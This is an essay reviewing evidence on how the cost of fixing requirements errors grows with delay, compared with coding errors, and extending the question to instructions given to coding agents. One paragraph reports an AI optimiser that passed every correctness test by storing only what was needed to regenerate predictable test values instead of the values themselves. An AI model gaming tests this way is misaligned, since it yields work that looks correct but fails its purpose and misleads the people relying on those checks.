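Evidence from a large system would help assess the third explanation. According to Menzies and colleagues, Walker Royce reported in 1998 that design changes to a safety-critical missile-defence system with a million lines of code took about twice as much effort as changes made during implementation and testing. He also reported that the cost of fixes rose only slowly through those later phases. The system was probably CCPDS-R, which Boehm and Basili used to show that good architecture can keep the cost of late repairs low.

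An earlier report on CCPDS-R, Royce's *Pragmatic Quality Metrics for Evolutionary Software Development Models* (1991), describes how the team at TRW worked. Programmers first wrote a working skeleton of the system, with its main components and the connections between them. They could run it early and see whether the parts fitted together, instead of finding out during testing. At design reviews the team demonstrated running software as well as presenting the design, because in Royce's experience reviewers treated a paper design as "innocent until proven guilty". The team considered ease of change the most important quality of software.

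This is good evidence that even a large system can avoid a steep curve. It is also evidence for early effort, since Boehm attributed the project's success to removing architectural risks at the start. But the curve may leave out the most relevant changes. The 1991 report draws on more than 1,500 change orders, but its quality measures exclude the customer's changes to the requirements. Royce excluded them because they tend to affect more of the system and vary too widely in size. If the 1998 figures follow the same rule, the gentle curve is weak evidence of what it cost to correct a wrong requirement.

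Royce also thought that written requirements were usually among the worst products of a project, because people had to agree on them before they knew enough. Advocates of agile methods build on the same complaint. One aim of Kent Beck's *Extreme Programming Explained* (2000) was to make late changes easier. Agile teams try to limit rework by releasing small pieces quickly, so that less work depends on a mistake by the time they find it. They also use automated tests and refactoring tools, which make that work easier to redo.

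Suppose the online shop releases a basic returns page after two weeks, and the page counts 30 days from the order instead of from delivery. A customer complains the next day. Nobody has built the warehouse screen or the reminder email yet, so the programmers change one function, run the tests and release a new version that afternoon. Even a very large program can be distributed quickly. Menzies and colleagues mention that Facebook could send a 1.5-gigabyte program to its servers in half an hour.

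Their 171 projects fit this argument but do not test it. The researchers never asked which teams considered themselves agile, and they note that there is little data on whether agile methods keep late changes inexpensive. The cycles were also short, and in a two-month project, a requirements error that lasts until system testing is only a few weeks old. Costs could stay flat from phase to phase and still rise steeply over years, because an error that survives many releases can gather as much dependent work as one in a long waterfall project. Menzies and colleagues allow that early mistakes in a basic architecture, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, may remain too expensive to correct, even if smaller systems on board, such as radar displays, can change easily.

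### A gentle rise in one safety-critical project

Derek Jones, who collects and reanalyses software engineering data, looked at one larger project in more detail. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), he plotted the fix times of about 7,000 defects against the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. Fix time did rise, roughly in proportion to the square root of that number:

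fix time ∝ √(number of phases between mistake and discovery)

In Jones's model, a defect found four phases after the mistake takes twice as long to fix as one found a single phase after it, and a defect found nine phases later takes three times as long. Increasing the delay from one phase to six multiplies the time by about 2.4. On Boehm's curve for large projects, where each stage multiplies the cost by about 2.2, the same increase multiplies it by about 50. Each further phase of delay adds less than the one before in Jones's model, but more in Boehm's.

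To draw the plot, Jones had to decide which main phase each smaller phase belonged to and treat neighbouring phases as equally far apart. He expects that a better model might change the curve's shape but would probably still show a rise. Many of the fixes took less than five minutes. Because the software was safety-critical, developers recorded every mistake, including small ones that another team would have corrected without recording them.

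The project was a good choice for studying requirements because, as Jones and Nichols (2021) explain in *The CESAW dataset*, it covered development from end to end and included a lot of requirements work, whereas many teams in the same collection mainly wrote code. But the plot combines defects introduced in any phase, so it has no separate curve for requirements errors. The paper is also not independent of the larger study, because Nichols worked on both, the data come from the same repository, and the developers used the same Team Software Process. It does give a clearer sign that defects take more effort to fix when they are found later, even on a disciplined project, though the increase is far less than a hundredfold.

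### After release

Recent open-source data cover part of the period that these records miss. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 defects found after release with the same number caught before release, all from projects written in C, C++ or Java. Reports of defects caught before release stayed open for a median of 14 days. For defects found after release, the median was 25 days in C and C++ projects and 28 days in Java projects.

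Repairs took about twice as long after release, but this is measured in calendar days, which include time when nobody was working on the problem. The median number of people involved stayed at two in C and C++ and rose only from two to three in Java. Corrections made after release were only slightly larger or more complex.

The method probably misses many requirements errors because Cotroneo and colleagues sorted reports automatically and excluded anything that looked like a feature request. If the refund system had no rule for discounted bundles, a user might well ask for one as a new feature, and the study would exclude the report. Open-source developers also avoid some costs that companies face after release. Jones notes that when a device has no suitable connection to the outside world, the customer may have to send it back or the maker may have to visit. Then even a one-line code fix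 can be extremely expensive to deliver, whatever kind of mistake it corrects.

### "Not proven" and "false"

In December 2018, members of a system safety mailing list argued about Bossavit's book. One member, Les Chambers, was alarmed because companies justify spending millions on checking software by pointing to rising repair costs. Morgan (2018), in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, made the more careful objection that "not proven" does not mean "not true", since Fermat's Last Theorem was true before Andrew Wiles proved it. Controlled trials in software engineering are difficult and expensive, so we should expect weak evidence even for correct claims. Morgan added that anyone who rejects a published result should have to show what was wrong with the investigation, and asked how many studies Bossavit had examined that rigorously.

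Morgan is right that a missing source cannot show that late repairs are cheap. But for the Pressman ratios, Bossavit had no investigation to examine, only a reference to course notes. The fix times from the 171 projects also contradict a large multiplier before delivery, at least for small projects run in that disciplined way. "Not proven" better describes the evidence on very large systems, errors that survive for years and repairs after release.

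In *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a message in the same discussion, Ladkin (2018) agrees that nobody has proved the claim but defends using a rough multiplier. Like McConnell, Ladkin reasons that each change causes several more at the next step, from requirements to design, then to code, then to tests. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these steps, so Ladkin suggests treating them as equal. Ladkin recalls that Boehm's figure was 4.6, which comes to about 97 over three steps. Others have said 10. Ladkin thinks the true number is unlikely to be 1 or 100,000, and that a roughly indicative number is better than none.

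This reasoning is based on the number of things that have to change, but the cost also depends on how long each change takes. If a tool can correct 20 places in the code in a minute, 20 changes may cost little more than one. In the table of requirements defects above, the ratio stays close to 1, the value Ladkin considers unlikely, all the way to unit testing.

Hillel Wayne teaches mathematical methods for checking software designs and so has a professional interest in early checking. In "I ****ing hate Science" (2021), published in the newsletter Computer Things, Wayne points out that the IBM study doesn't exist, that the projects studied by Menzies and colleagues all used a heavyweight process, and that researchers don't agree on what counts as a defect. Wayne still thinks, tentatively, that late bugs cost more, because in an analysis by Dewayne Perry, the bugs that took six days or more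 to fix tended to involve features that interfered with each other or a whole system that ran too slowly. Wayne thinks these problems are easier to catch in the requirements or in a model of the design than in finished code. If so, bugs found late may be expensive partly because of what kind of bugs they are, and not only because of the delay.

The size of the multiplier matters because looking for errors early takes time. Suppose a reviewer needs five hours to find one mistake in the refund rules, and correcting it takes half an hour. If the repair would take twice as long in system testing, five hours of review would save only half an hour of repair. If it would take 20 times as long, the review would save nine and a half hours and be worth doing. Jones argues that people who say early detection saves money overlook the effort of finding errors, and that this effort is sometimes greater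 at the start of a project, because people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try software that runs.

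## Requirements errors and coding errors compared directly

Delay could make a defect more expensive to repair whatever its origin. To find out whether requirements errors are costly in themselves, we need records that compare them with coding errors on the same project. The few that exist suggest that a requirements error takes perhaps two or three times as long to repair as other errors. Which kind is more common varies between these records, and in the one set that covers live operation, coding errors caused more failures than requirements errors did.

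### How often each kind occurs

Two of the oldest counts attribute nearly half of all errors to specifications. *An analysis of errors and their causes in system programs* (Endres, 1975) examined errors that IBM found while testing its operating system DOS/VS. *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) reports that 46 percent of those errors involved a misunderstanding of what a module was supposed to do. The share was 48 percent in Basili and Perricone's own study of a 90,000-line program for planning satellite missions, where programmers filled in a form for each change over 33 months.

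That 48 percent covers requirements and specifications that were "incorrect or misinterpreted", so it includes cases where a programmer misread a sound requirement. Basili and Perricone's categories don't separate out those cases, so the share of true requirements errors was probably below 48 percent. Many of the specifications also described single modules, which made them closer to the subgoals a planner gives a programmer than to a customer's requests.

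Basili and Perricone's own evidence doesn't support their conclusion that most software errors, whatever the environment, come from poorly written or poorly understood specifications. Neither 46 nor 48 percent is a majority, and in another system from the same organisation most errors lay in the design or coding of a single component. The developers of that system knew the application well and had fairly stable requirements. The developers of the satellite-planning program were new to the application, faced requirements that kept growing, and adapted many modules from older software. Those modules accounted for 28 of the 48 percentage points. Basili and Perricone suggest that the old specifications had not been defined well enough for the modules to work in slightly different circumstances.

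Later records from two much larger systems give lower shares. *Exploring the missing link* (Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova, 2012) analysed 1,257 completed change requests from a safety-critical NASA mission with more than two million lines of code. Each request described a failure, or a fault that could have caused one. Requirements faults accounted for 34.1 percent and coding faults for 33.7 percent.

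Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, surveyed the people who handled problem reports from testing one release at AT&T. Requirements accounted for 4.9 percent of the reports, compared with 10.6 percent for design and 18.2 percent for coding. The remaining reports included duplicates, false alarms and trouble with the test equipment. Without those, requirements caused about 15 percent of the faults and coding 54 percent.

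| | Share blamed on requirements or specifications | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Endres | 46% | Errors from testing an operating system |
| Basili and Perricone | 48% | Errors in the code, from programming to maintenance |
| Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova | 34% | Failures and potential failures over almost ten years |
| Perry and Stieg | 15% | Requirements, design and coding faults found in testing |

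Part of the spread comes from when people started counting. AT&T began tracking problems only at testing, so its data leave out requirements errors that reviewers had already caught. The NASA records include many errors caught early. In 59 percent of the requirements faults, people changed only the requirements documents, which Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova take as a sign that most were found before the code was written. Among faults whose repair clearly involved changing code, their table gives 158 requirements faults and 375 coding faults. Coding faults were therefore more than twice as common in this group, although the two kinds were about equally common in the full records.

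In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) asked practitioners at 228 companies in ten countries to choose their five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, with 109 votes. Poor communication with the customer received 93, and requirements that were too abstract received 76.

This is good evidence that missing requirements trouble many companies, and it agrees with the earlier finding that they are the most commonly reported requirements flaw. It can't show that missing requirements are more common than coding errors, because all 21 options were problems with requirements work and its setting. The researchers invited one person to answer for each company, or for each unit of a large one, and nearly a third of the answers came from Brazil. The 109 votes represent 48 percent of the companies,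 a figure unrelated to Basili and Perricone's 48 percent, which is a share of errors.

### How people decide where an error came from

The rule for classifying defects after the event can change the share attributed to requirements. NASA's analysts recorded one root cause for each failure, so they classified a coding error that came from a missing requirement as a requirements fault. Perry and Stieg asked in which phase each fault had entered and, separately, what the underlying cause was for design and coding faults. Respondents traced 7.4 percent of these design and coding faults to missing or ambiguous requirements. Counting those as requirements faults, as NASA's rule would, would raise the requirements share in the AT&T data from about 15 to 21 percent.

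Some projects also fix a "coding" fault by changing the requirement and leaving the code as it is, which happened with about 6 percent of coding faults in the NASA records. Project staff explained that programmers had sometimes written code as they discovered what the mission needed, and someone then filed a request to update the requirements to match. These faults could just as well be classified as missing requirements.

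Integration faults made up 22 percent of the NASA total, and changes to requirements documents alone fixed 72 percent of them. The mission kept lists of commands and values in those documents, and the software used the lists directly. Changing such a list is much like changing code, so these fixes don't necessarily show that the requirements were bad.

Ordinary problem report forms may hide requirements errors altogether. Glass's *Persistent Software Errors* reproduces a form that let the analyst tick "Coding Error", "Design Error", "Software Not in Error" or "Others". If a customer complained that a shop's software had no rule for discounted bundles, the analyst could reasonably tick "Software Not in Error", because the code met its specification.

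Hindsight has the opposite effect, making coding errors look like requirements errors. Suppose a coding bug makes a refund system pay every customer twice. Somebody will notice afterwards that no requirement said "never pay the same refund twice", and may record the cause as a missing requirement. But nobody would normally write that requirement, because any competent programmer would take it for granted. People can reclassify almost any bug this way, because they can always imagine a more detailed specification that would have ruled it out. They are most tempted to do so after a serious failure, when they look hardest for something that could have prevented it.

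Faulty memory and record-keeping also distort the data. The AT&T respondents answered between one and nine months after the repair, and their managers allowed no checks on the answers. About a third of those surveyed never replied. At the Software Engineering Laboratory, where Basili and Perricone worked with the satellite data, a review of the forms raised the share of errors blamed on an earlier faulty repair from 2 to 6 percent. The programmers often hadn't known that a colleague's fix months earlier was the cause. A difference of a few percentage points between requirements and coding errors, like the one in the NASA records, therefore means very little.

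### How long each kind takes to repair

Basili and Perricone give repair times by error type only for the five modules with the most errors. Three of these modules were adapted from older software and two were new.

| Type of error | Adapted modules | New modules |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood or incorrect specifications or requirements | 8 errors, 24 hours each | 8 errors, 32 hours each |
| Incorrect design or coding | 5 errors, 16 hours each | 3 errors, half an hour each |
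| Clerical | 2 errors, 4.5 hours each | 1 error, half an hour |

Averaged over all five modules, errors blamed on the specification took about 28 hours each and design or coding errors about 10. But the ratio is 1.5 in the adapted modules and 64 in the new ones, so 27 errors are too few to give a reliable ratio. The hours are also rough, because programmers ticked one of four time bands and the researchers assigned a typical time to each, with 32 hours for anything over three days. The eight specification errors in the new modules must all have fallen in that top band, so they may have taken much longer than 32 hours each. They may also stem from fewer than eight misunderstandings, because the researchers counted every place where the code was wrong as a separate error.

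Perry and Stieg's survey is larger, though they could not publish the number of faults. It has the advantage of comparing repairs made in the same testing period, so delay between phases explains less of the difference. For each design or coding fault, respondents said how long it took to design, code, document and test the fix. The researchers assumed 1 day for repairs that took less than a day, 3 for those that took one to five days, 15 for six to 30 days, and 30 for anything longer. For missing or incomplete requirements, the average works out as follows:

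(0.26 × 1) + (0.44 × 3) + (0.24 × 15) + (0.06 × 30) = about 7 days

The same calculation for the other main causes gives these figures:

| Underlying cause, according to respondents | Share of design and coding faults | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete requirements | 5.4% | 7.0 |
| Missing or incomplete design | 25.2% | 6.5 |
| Lack of knowledge | 17.8% | 5.3 |
| Ambiguous design | 9.8% | 4.6 |
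| No underlying cause given | 20.5% | 4.1 |

The last row is the closest to plain coding errors. It includes many slips with no deeper cause, such as a badly written loop. A fault caused by a missing requirement took about 1.7 times as long to fix as one in that row. But it took hardly longer than one caused by a missing piece of the design, and the survey's statistical test identified missing design, not missing requirements, as slower to fix than expected.

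Ambiguous requirements may have been worse. Perry and Stieg ranked them as the slowest cause, with a score equal to 9.4 days, but the percentages printed beside that score add up to only 85 and don't yield that score. If the missing 15 percent is the only misprint, the true average is between 6.7 and 11 days. Ambiguous requirements caused 2 percent of these faults, so even the correct figure would be based on few cases.

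Missing and ambiguous requirements together caused 7.4 percent of the design and coding faults. Based on these averages, fixing those faults took about 10 percent of the repair time for all design and coding faults, while fixing faults caused by missing design took about 30 percent. Each fault caused by requirements problems took fairly long to fix, but together they accounted for a small share of the repair time, as in the invented table of refund defects. These estimates exclude the faults that AT&T assigned to the requirements phase itself, for which the survey collected no repair times.

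Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova left repair effort to later work, but their 2012 paper does show what people had to change. Among requirements faults whose repair involved code, about 70 percent also needed a change to the requirements, compared with 17 percent of coding faults whose repair involved code. This fits the argument that a requirements error affects more than one piece of work, but it doesn't show that the error spreads widely through the code. In the satellite-planning program, programmers could correct 89 percent of all errors by changing a single module. The programmers blamed nearly half the errors on specifications, so many specification errors must have been fixable within one module.

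*SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can find flaws in proposed software designs, cites a more recent comparison of design and implementation flaws. It comes from a 2018 study by Alquraan and colleagues of failures that occur when parts of a distributed system lose contact with each other. Failures caused by design flaws took a mean of 205 days to resolve, and those caused by implementation flaws took 81.

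The ratio of about 2.5 is in line with the older figures, but it measures elapsed days, not effort. A design flaw may stay open longer because the developers have to agree on what the system should do before anyone can start fixing it. Design flaws are also similar to requirements errors but not the same. A team can have a clear requirement, such as "never lose a customer's data when the network fails", and still choose a design that cannot meet it. Failures of this kind are also unusual and difficult, so the ratio may not hold for a simpler feature such as a returns page.

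Better evidence could come from existing records. The CESAW collection, which Jones and Nichols describe, has 35,367 defects from projects that ran between 2010 and 2017, with the phases in which each was introduced and found and the time taken to fix it. But their paper analyses tasks instead of defects, and Jones's plot in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* groups repairs by the distance between those phases. Menzies and colleagues had similar data and also used it to study delay. Isolating the effect of origin would require comparing requirements and coding errors found in the same phase of the same projects, preferably with similar severity.

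Requirements errors and coding errors may differ more in the effort needed to find them than in the effort needed to repair them. Nichols found that tools that scan source code for likely mistakes did not slow down initial development, because finding and fixing a problem this way was so much faster than dealing with it in testing. Such a tool can detect an unset variable, but it can't detect that the shop's owner meant 30 days from delivery unless somebody has written that down. However, Perry and Stieg found that faults rooted in the requirements were about as easy to reproduce as the others, though their survey covers only faults that testers had already noticed.

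### How much damage each kind does

A requirements error can do damage because tests written from the specification would not be expected to reveal it. *SLR-Eval* illustrates how this could happen with a real proposal about Kubernetes, an open-source system that shares a cluster of computers among many programs. Some jobs, such as training a large AI model, can only make progress when all their parts run at once. A cluster might have four graphics processors and receive two jobs that need four each.

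1. The existing scheduler places one part at a time. It may give two processors to each job, and then both jobs wait forever for processors that the other one holds.
2. The proposal was meant to prevent this by starting all the parts of a job together or none of them.
3. It specified that the scheduler would still place one part at a time, but would hold each processor until it had found room for the whole job. If that took too long, a time limit would expire and the scheduler would release the processors.
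4. A programmer could implement this exactly. A tester could then submit one job to an empty cluster and see all four parts start together. The tester could also submit a job that was too big and see the scheduler release the processors on time. Both tests would pass.
5. When two jobs arrive together, the scheduler can still give two processors to each, and they block one another as before. Because the proposal let each job choose its own time limit, one with a long limit could hold scarce processors and keep others out.

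Reviewers of the proposal noticed the problem, so the damage was avoided. Within a year, developers had merged at least 23 sets of changes for the feature and its supporting parts, about 32,800 lines in all. The case shows how correct code can fail at its purpose, but not how often that happens compared with ordinary bugs.

A direct comparison from the NASA mission favours the opposite view. Coding faults caused 53 percent of the 42 failures that occurred in orbit, compared with 34 percent of all 1,257 failures and potential failures. With only 42 cases, the true share in orbit could easily be 15 points higher or lower, but it would still be at least as high as in the full set.

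About 22 of the 424 coding faults led to a failure in orbit. At most 20 of the 429 requirements faults did, since there were only 20 other failures. By this rough comparison, a requirements fault on this mission was no more likely than a coding fault to get through to operation. NASA may have checked its requirements unusually well, since people evidently caught most of the requirements faults while they were still on paper. A company that reviews its code carefully but hardly checks its requirements might find that requirements faults get through more often.

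Counting failures gives a lost spacecraft and a garbled status message equal weight, so the 53 percent doesn't measure which kind of fault did the most harm. Repair cost doesn't measure that harm either. For more than a quarter of the NASA change requests, someone wrote a note telling operators how to work around the problem, such as by avoiding a certain sequence of commands. The mission could also issue a waiver, which accepts that the software will not meet a requirement. A waiver takes almost no repair time, but the limitation remains for the mission to work around.

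Practitioners do link requirements problems to project failure. In the survey by Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 43 of the 109 people who chose incomplete or hidden requirements as a problem (39 percent) also called them a major cause of project failure. The rate was higher for changing goals and requirements (39 of 76, or 51 percent) and for poor communication with the customer (45 of 93, or 48 percent). Goals can change without any mistake in the original requirements, so some of the reported problems would have occurred even with a perfect specification. These answers are also opinions, and programmers and managers may be more comfortable blaming an unclear brief than their own work.

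Famous accidents are weaker evidence than they seem, because accident reports don't show how many errors of each kind caused no accident. McConnell's two space failures of 1999 are remembered because they were so expensive, while nobody collects the thousands of requirements errors that caused a minor nuisance. Suppose investigators trace six out of ten accidents to requirements and four to code. If the systems involved contained 1,000 requirements errors and 10,000 coding errors, each requirements error was 15 times as likely as a coding error to cause an accident. If they contained 10,000 requirements errors and 1,000 coding errors, each coding error was almost seven times as likely to cause one.

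## Three views of human instructions to coding agents

Some engineers and researchers expect a bad instruction to a coding agent to cost more than the same mistake in a traditional specification, because an agent can build a great deal on the mistake before anyone notices. Others expect it to cost less, because an agent can rewrite the code in minutes even when the mistake is found late. A more optimistic possibility is that capable agents will catch most of these mistakes themselves.

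### When code is cheap, judgement is scarce

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that the time between having an idea and building it, once six to twelve months, had fallen to perhaps a week. Wu concluded that engineers needed a better sense of what was worth building, and that skill at execution mattered a bit less in most products.

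*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one software engineering professor spent 12 weeks using coding agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The system came to 420,000 lines of production code, compared with about 100,000 lines the professor had written in their career before then. The scarce human work was recognising which of the agents' failures revealed a missing rule and adding that rule.

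When agents speed up coding, mistakes about what to build take up a larger share of development time, even if they become no more common. Suppose a feature takes ten hours to code and the team loses two more to a misunderstood requirement. The misunderstanding accounts for a sixth of the 12 hours. If an agent cuts the coding to one hour and nothing else changes, the misunderstanding accounts for two-thirds of the three hours.

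Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, make the stronger claim that the more capable AI becomes at generating software, the more we depend on good specifications written by people. An experienced developer may notice a contradiction and ask about it, while an AI system may write plausible code for the flawed specification. It may then write the tests and documentation from the same misreading. In a human team, the programmer and the tester might read the shop's 30-day rule differently, and a failed test would expose the ambiguity. If one agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests will probably pass despite the ambiguity.

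Sirqueira and Faciroli also coin the term "specification debt" for a build-up of incomplete, inconsistent, redundant or poorly explained specifications that makes software harder to generate and change. The term is modelled on technical debt, which means shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. If a team's specification for refund code has no rule for discounted bundles, the agent may handle them differently each time the team regenerates the code.

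Agents can also exploit gaps in a specification that would be harmless if people were doing the work. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI optimiser that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The test values were predictable, so the optimiser saved only the number needed to regenerate them instead of the values themselves. The new version ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. Nobody had specified that the store must keep the values it receives, because any competent programmer would assume it. If agents don't reliably share such assumptions, specification writers may have to state things they could once safely leave out.

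Some evidence suggests that the person's understanding of the problem matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI classifiers to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15 percent of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at intermediate level or above. A coding background made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. But the classifier rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions, and the study can't separate the effect of clear instructions from other things experts do well.

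AI also seems to save much less time on delivering software than on writing it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. With autonomous agents, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. Something other than writing code must be holding releases back, which could be deciding what to build but could also be testing or review. At Google, developers spend an average of about an hour actively working to get each of their own changes through review.

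The evidence for the paradox is thinner. Sirqueira and Faciroli cite an experiment on regulatory text in which models received either an isolated sentence or the whole paragraph. The extra context raised accuracy from 41 to 81 percent for GPT-4 and from 30 to 63 percent for the weaker GPT-3.5. Accuracy roughly doubled for both, so the experiment shows that context helps, but it does not show that more capable models depend on it more.

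### When rewriting is cheap, people can learn by looking

Thariq Shihipar, Wu's colleague on Claude Code, told Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, that "rewrites are now good". This reverses the traditional advice never to rewrite a working system from scratch. Willison added that a wrong product decision now costs much less than it used to. In *Writing code is cheap now*, he advises people to try even the ideas that don't seem worth the time, because at worst they will find ten minutes later that they have wasted some computing.

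This weakens Boehm and McConnell's explanation for why late fixes are expensive. If an agent needs only minutes to redo all the work that depends on a mistake, the amount of that work matters much less.

Working versions also reveal wants that nobody could have written down beforehand. Wu never saw the need for a feature that lets people control a Claude Code session on their laptop from their phone. After the team released it, many users told Wu that they plugged in their laptops every night and kept working from the couch. In *Product development in the agentic era*, Yan describes a similar case at another Anthropic team, which was designing an interface for other programmers to build on. Yan and colleagues built prototypes with early versions of the interface and changed its design several times as a result. Yan thinks even several weeks of reviewing documents would not have revealed the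 need for those changes.

Many people who hold this view are critics of spec-driven development. Böckeler's *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* defines this as writing a specification before writing code with AI, so that the specification becomes the source of truth for both the human and the AI. Zaninotto's *Spec-Driven Development* (2025) calls it a return to waterfall. In one example, a developer wanted a time-tracking app to display the current date, and the tool generated eight files with 1,300 lines of text. Zaninotto prefers to pick the riskiest assumption about a product, build the simplest experiment to test it, and repeat. This approach produced a 3D sculpting tool in about ten hours, from instructions that were often short and vague and sometimes led to dead ends.

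Kent Beck, the creator of Extreme Programming, objects to the assumption that nobody will learn anything during implementation that would change the specification. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes Beck and agrees that people need to experiment before they can write a worthwhile specification. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, replies that critics have misunderstood the method, because the specification is meant to change along with the software. That would answer Beck's objection, but not Zaninotto's complaint about how much text developers have to read and correct.

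Tornhill, in *A Blast from the Past*, also thinks people discover what they need by implementing it, but is much less comfortable with leaving implementation to agents. Each written requirement leads to tens of smaller, unwritten ones, which programmers used to find and settle as they worked. If an agent settles them by guessing, people have to work out afterwards what it decided, much as they would with an old system that nobody understands.

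Looking at the result can replace that learning for some software, but not all. Zaninotto could build a sculpting tool without reading its code because most of what matters in such a tool is visible on the screen. But if the online shop's code counts the 30-day refund period from the order instead of from delivery, someone who tests it with a parcel that arrived the day after it was ordered will see nothing wrong.

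Shihipar's best example of a cheap rewrite has a similar limitation. Anthropic rewrote Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, in a different programming language and now uses the new version. Shihipar pointed out that an existing codebase is a specification, perhaps the only one, and that a rewrite needs a good set of tests. The Bun project therefore shows that rebuilding software is cheap when people already agree on what it should do. If the shop's old code counted from the order date, a faithful rewrite would too.

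Some organisations are willing to throw away and rewrite code for prototypes but not for finished software. A designer at the trading firm Jane Street makes working prototypes with Claude Code and tells reviewers to treat them as proposals with disposable code. If the reviewers like the idea, they write the production version separately.

### Agents might catch the flaws themselves

An agent can search a whole codebase and the internet quickly, so it might notice things that a busy analyst would miss. Given the refund specification, it could point out the contradiction about postage or the missing rule for bundles, and ask the owner before writing any code. Where the answer is fairly obvious, it could make the sensible choice and leave a note. If agents did this reliably, most requirements errors would take a few minutes of conversation to resolve.

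Wu comes close to this view. Anthropic tries to make Claude follow people's intent even when they express it vaguely, and Wu said that "even when you're not specific, we teach Claude to make good assumptions". Wu still advised people to be as specific as they can.

The Claude Code team has also found that its newest models need less instruction, and for those models it cut the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every task, by 80 percent. One of the old instructions told the agent always to check its work after changing what users see. Wu said some instructions like this were right about 90 percent of the time, but this one made little sense for changing a few words on a button. The team replaced it with an explanation of why checking matters. This is some evidence against the claim that more capable AI needs more careful specifications, although it concerns how the agent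 should work rather than what it should build.

Shihipar's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives practical ways to use an agent to find flaws. Before starting unfamiliar work, Shihipar asks Claude for a "blind spot pass" to identify what the user doesn't know to ask about. Shihipar also asks Claude to interview the user one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the architecture. Boehm also favoured dealing with architectural risks first.

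In these examples, though, the person has to suspect a gap and ask for help. Shihipar also warns that if instructions are too specific, Claude will follow them even when changing course would be better, and if they are too vague, it will often fall back on industry practice that may not suit the task. Shihipar felt that Claude Fable was the first model whose quality of work depended mainly on how well the user could clarify what was unknown. Shihipar welcomes rewrites but still thinks it is better to find gaps in the instructions early, because a preference discovered during implementation can take relatively more work to meet, since a small change to the specification can require very different code.

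Claude Code asks questions without being prompted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, and The Decoder reports that on complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. However, the questions may have been unrelated to flaws in the instructions.

Krentsel and colleagues make the more basic objection that adding more AI reviewers doesn't help much if they all read the same flawed documents, because the documents don't show whether their contents match what people want. This seems right for a rule that is clear but wrong. "30 days from the order" is consistent, testable and common enough in real shops that a reviewer would have no reason to question it.

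But agents increasingly have access to more than the specification. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a company's Slack, can search all its public channels. If the shop's owner had posted a message there telling the warehouse staff that customers get 30 days from the day the parcel arrives, an agent could find it and point out the discrepancy. If the owner never wrote the rule down, the agent would have to ask. We should therefore expect agents to catch contradictions and visible gaps more easily than rules that are simply wrong.

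### How a subgoal differs from a classic requirement

A subgoal usually differs from a requirement for a whole system in ways that affect the cost of a mistake:

| | Classic requirement | Subgoal for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | May affect many modules, tests and manuals | Often one function, fix or small feature |
| Lifetime | Often the life of the system | Often a single session |
| What the worker can see of the purpose | Whatever the team learns from the specification, the client and past work | The instruction, the code and any records the agent can search |
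| When a human first sees the result | Weeks or months later in a waterfall project | Often at the end of the agent's turn |

Most of these differences should make a flawed subgoal easier to fix. In Anthropic's session data, a typical session had about four turns, and each instruction set off around ten actions by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Someone who checks the work after every ten actions will probably notice an obvious misunderstanding before much else depends on it.

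The differences shrink as people delegate more. An instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, and some instructions led to more than 100. The study also excluded sessions that ran without a person, which are a substantial share of use.

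Some instructions also last much longer than a session. Wu described telling Claude Tag to watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each one and alert the engineer who last worked on that code. The agent does this for as long as the channel exists. A mistake in such an instruction could affect how the agent handles every later bug report, much as a bad requirement affects every module built on it. Claude Tag already produces 65 percent of the code changes that Anthropic's product engineering team adopts.

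A short-lived subgoal can produce code that lasts for years. A specification records what people asked for, so someone can later compare the refund code with it. If the only record was a message in a closed session, the next programmer can see that the code counts from the order date but not whether anyone intended it to. Shihipar asks Claude to record its decisions and any departures from the plan in a file, which would help that programmer if the team kept it.

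### A simple cost model

The disagreement becomes clearer if we write down what a flawed instruction costs. The values here are invented:

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of instructions that are flawed | 0.3 |
| d | Share of flawed instructions that the agent catches | 0.35 |
| a | Human time to answer a question | 5 minutes |
| r | Rework after a missed flaw | 60 minutes |
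| h | Human time to discover a missed flaw | 60 minutes |
| f | Share of sound instructions on which the agent asks needlessly | 0.2 |

The average cost per task has three parts, for caught flaws, missed flaws and needless questions:

cost per task = p·d·a + p(1 − d)(r + h) + (1 − p)·f·a

With these values, missed flaws account for about 23.4 of the roughly 24.6 minutes lost per task. Needless questions add about 0.7 minutes and caught flaws about 0.5.

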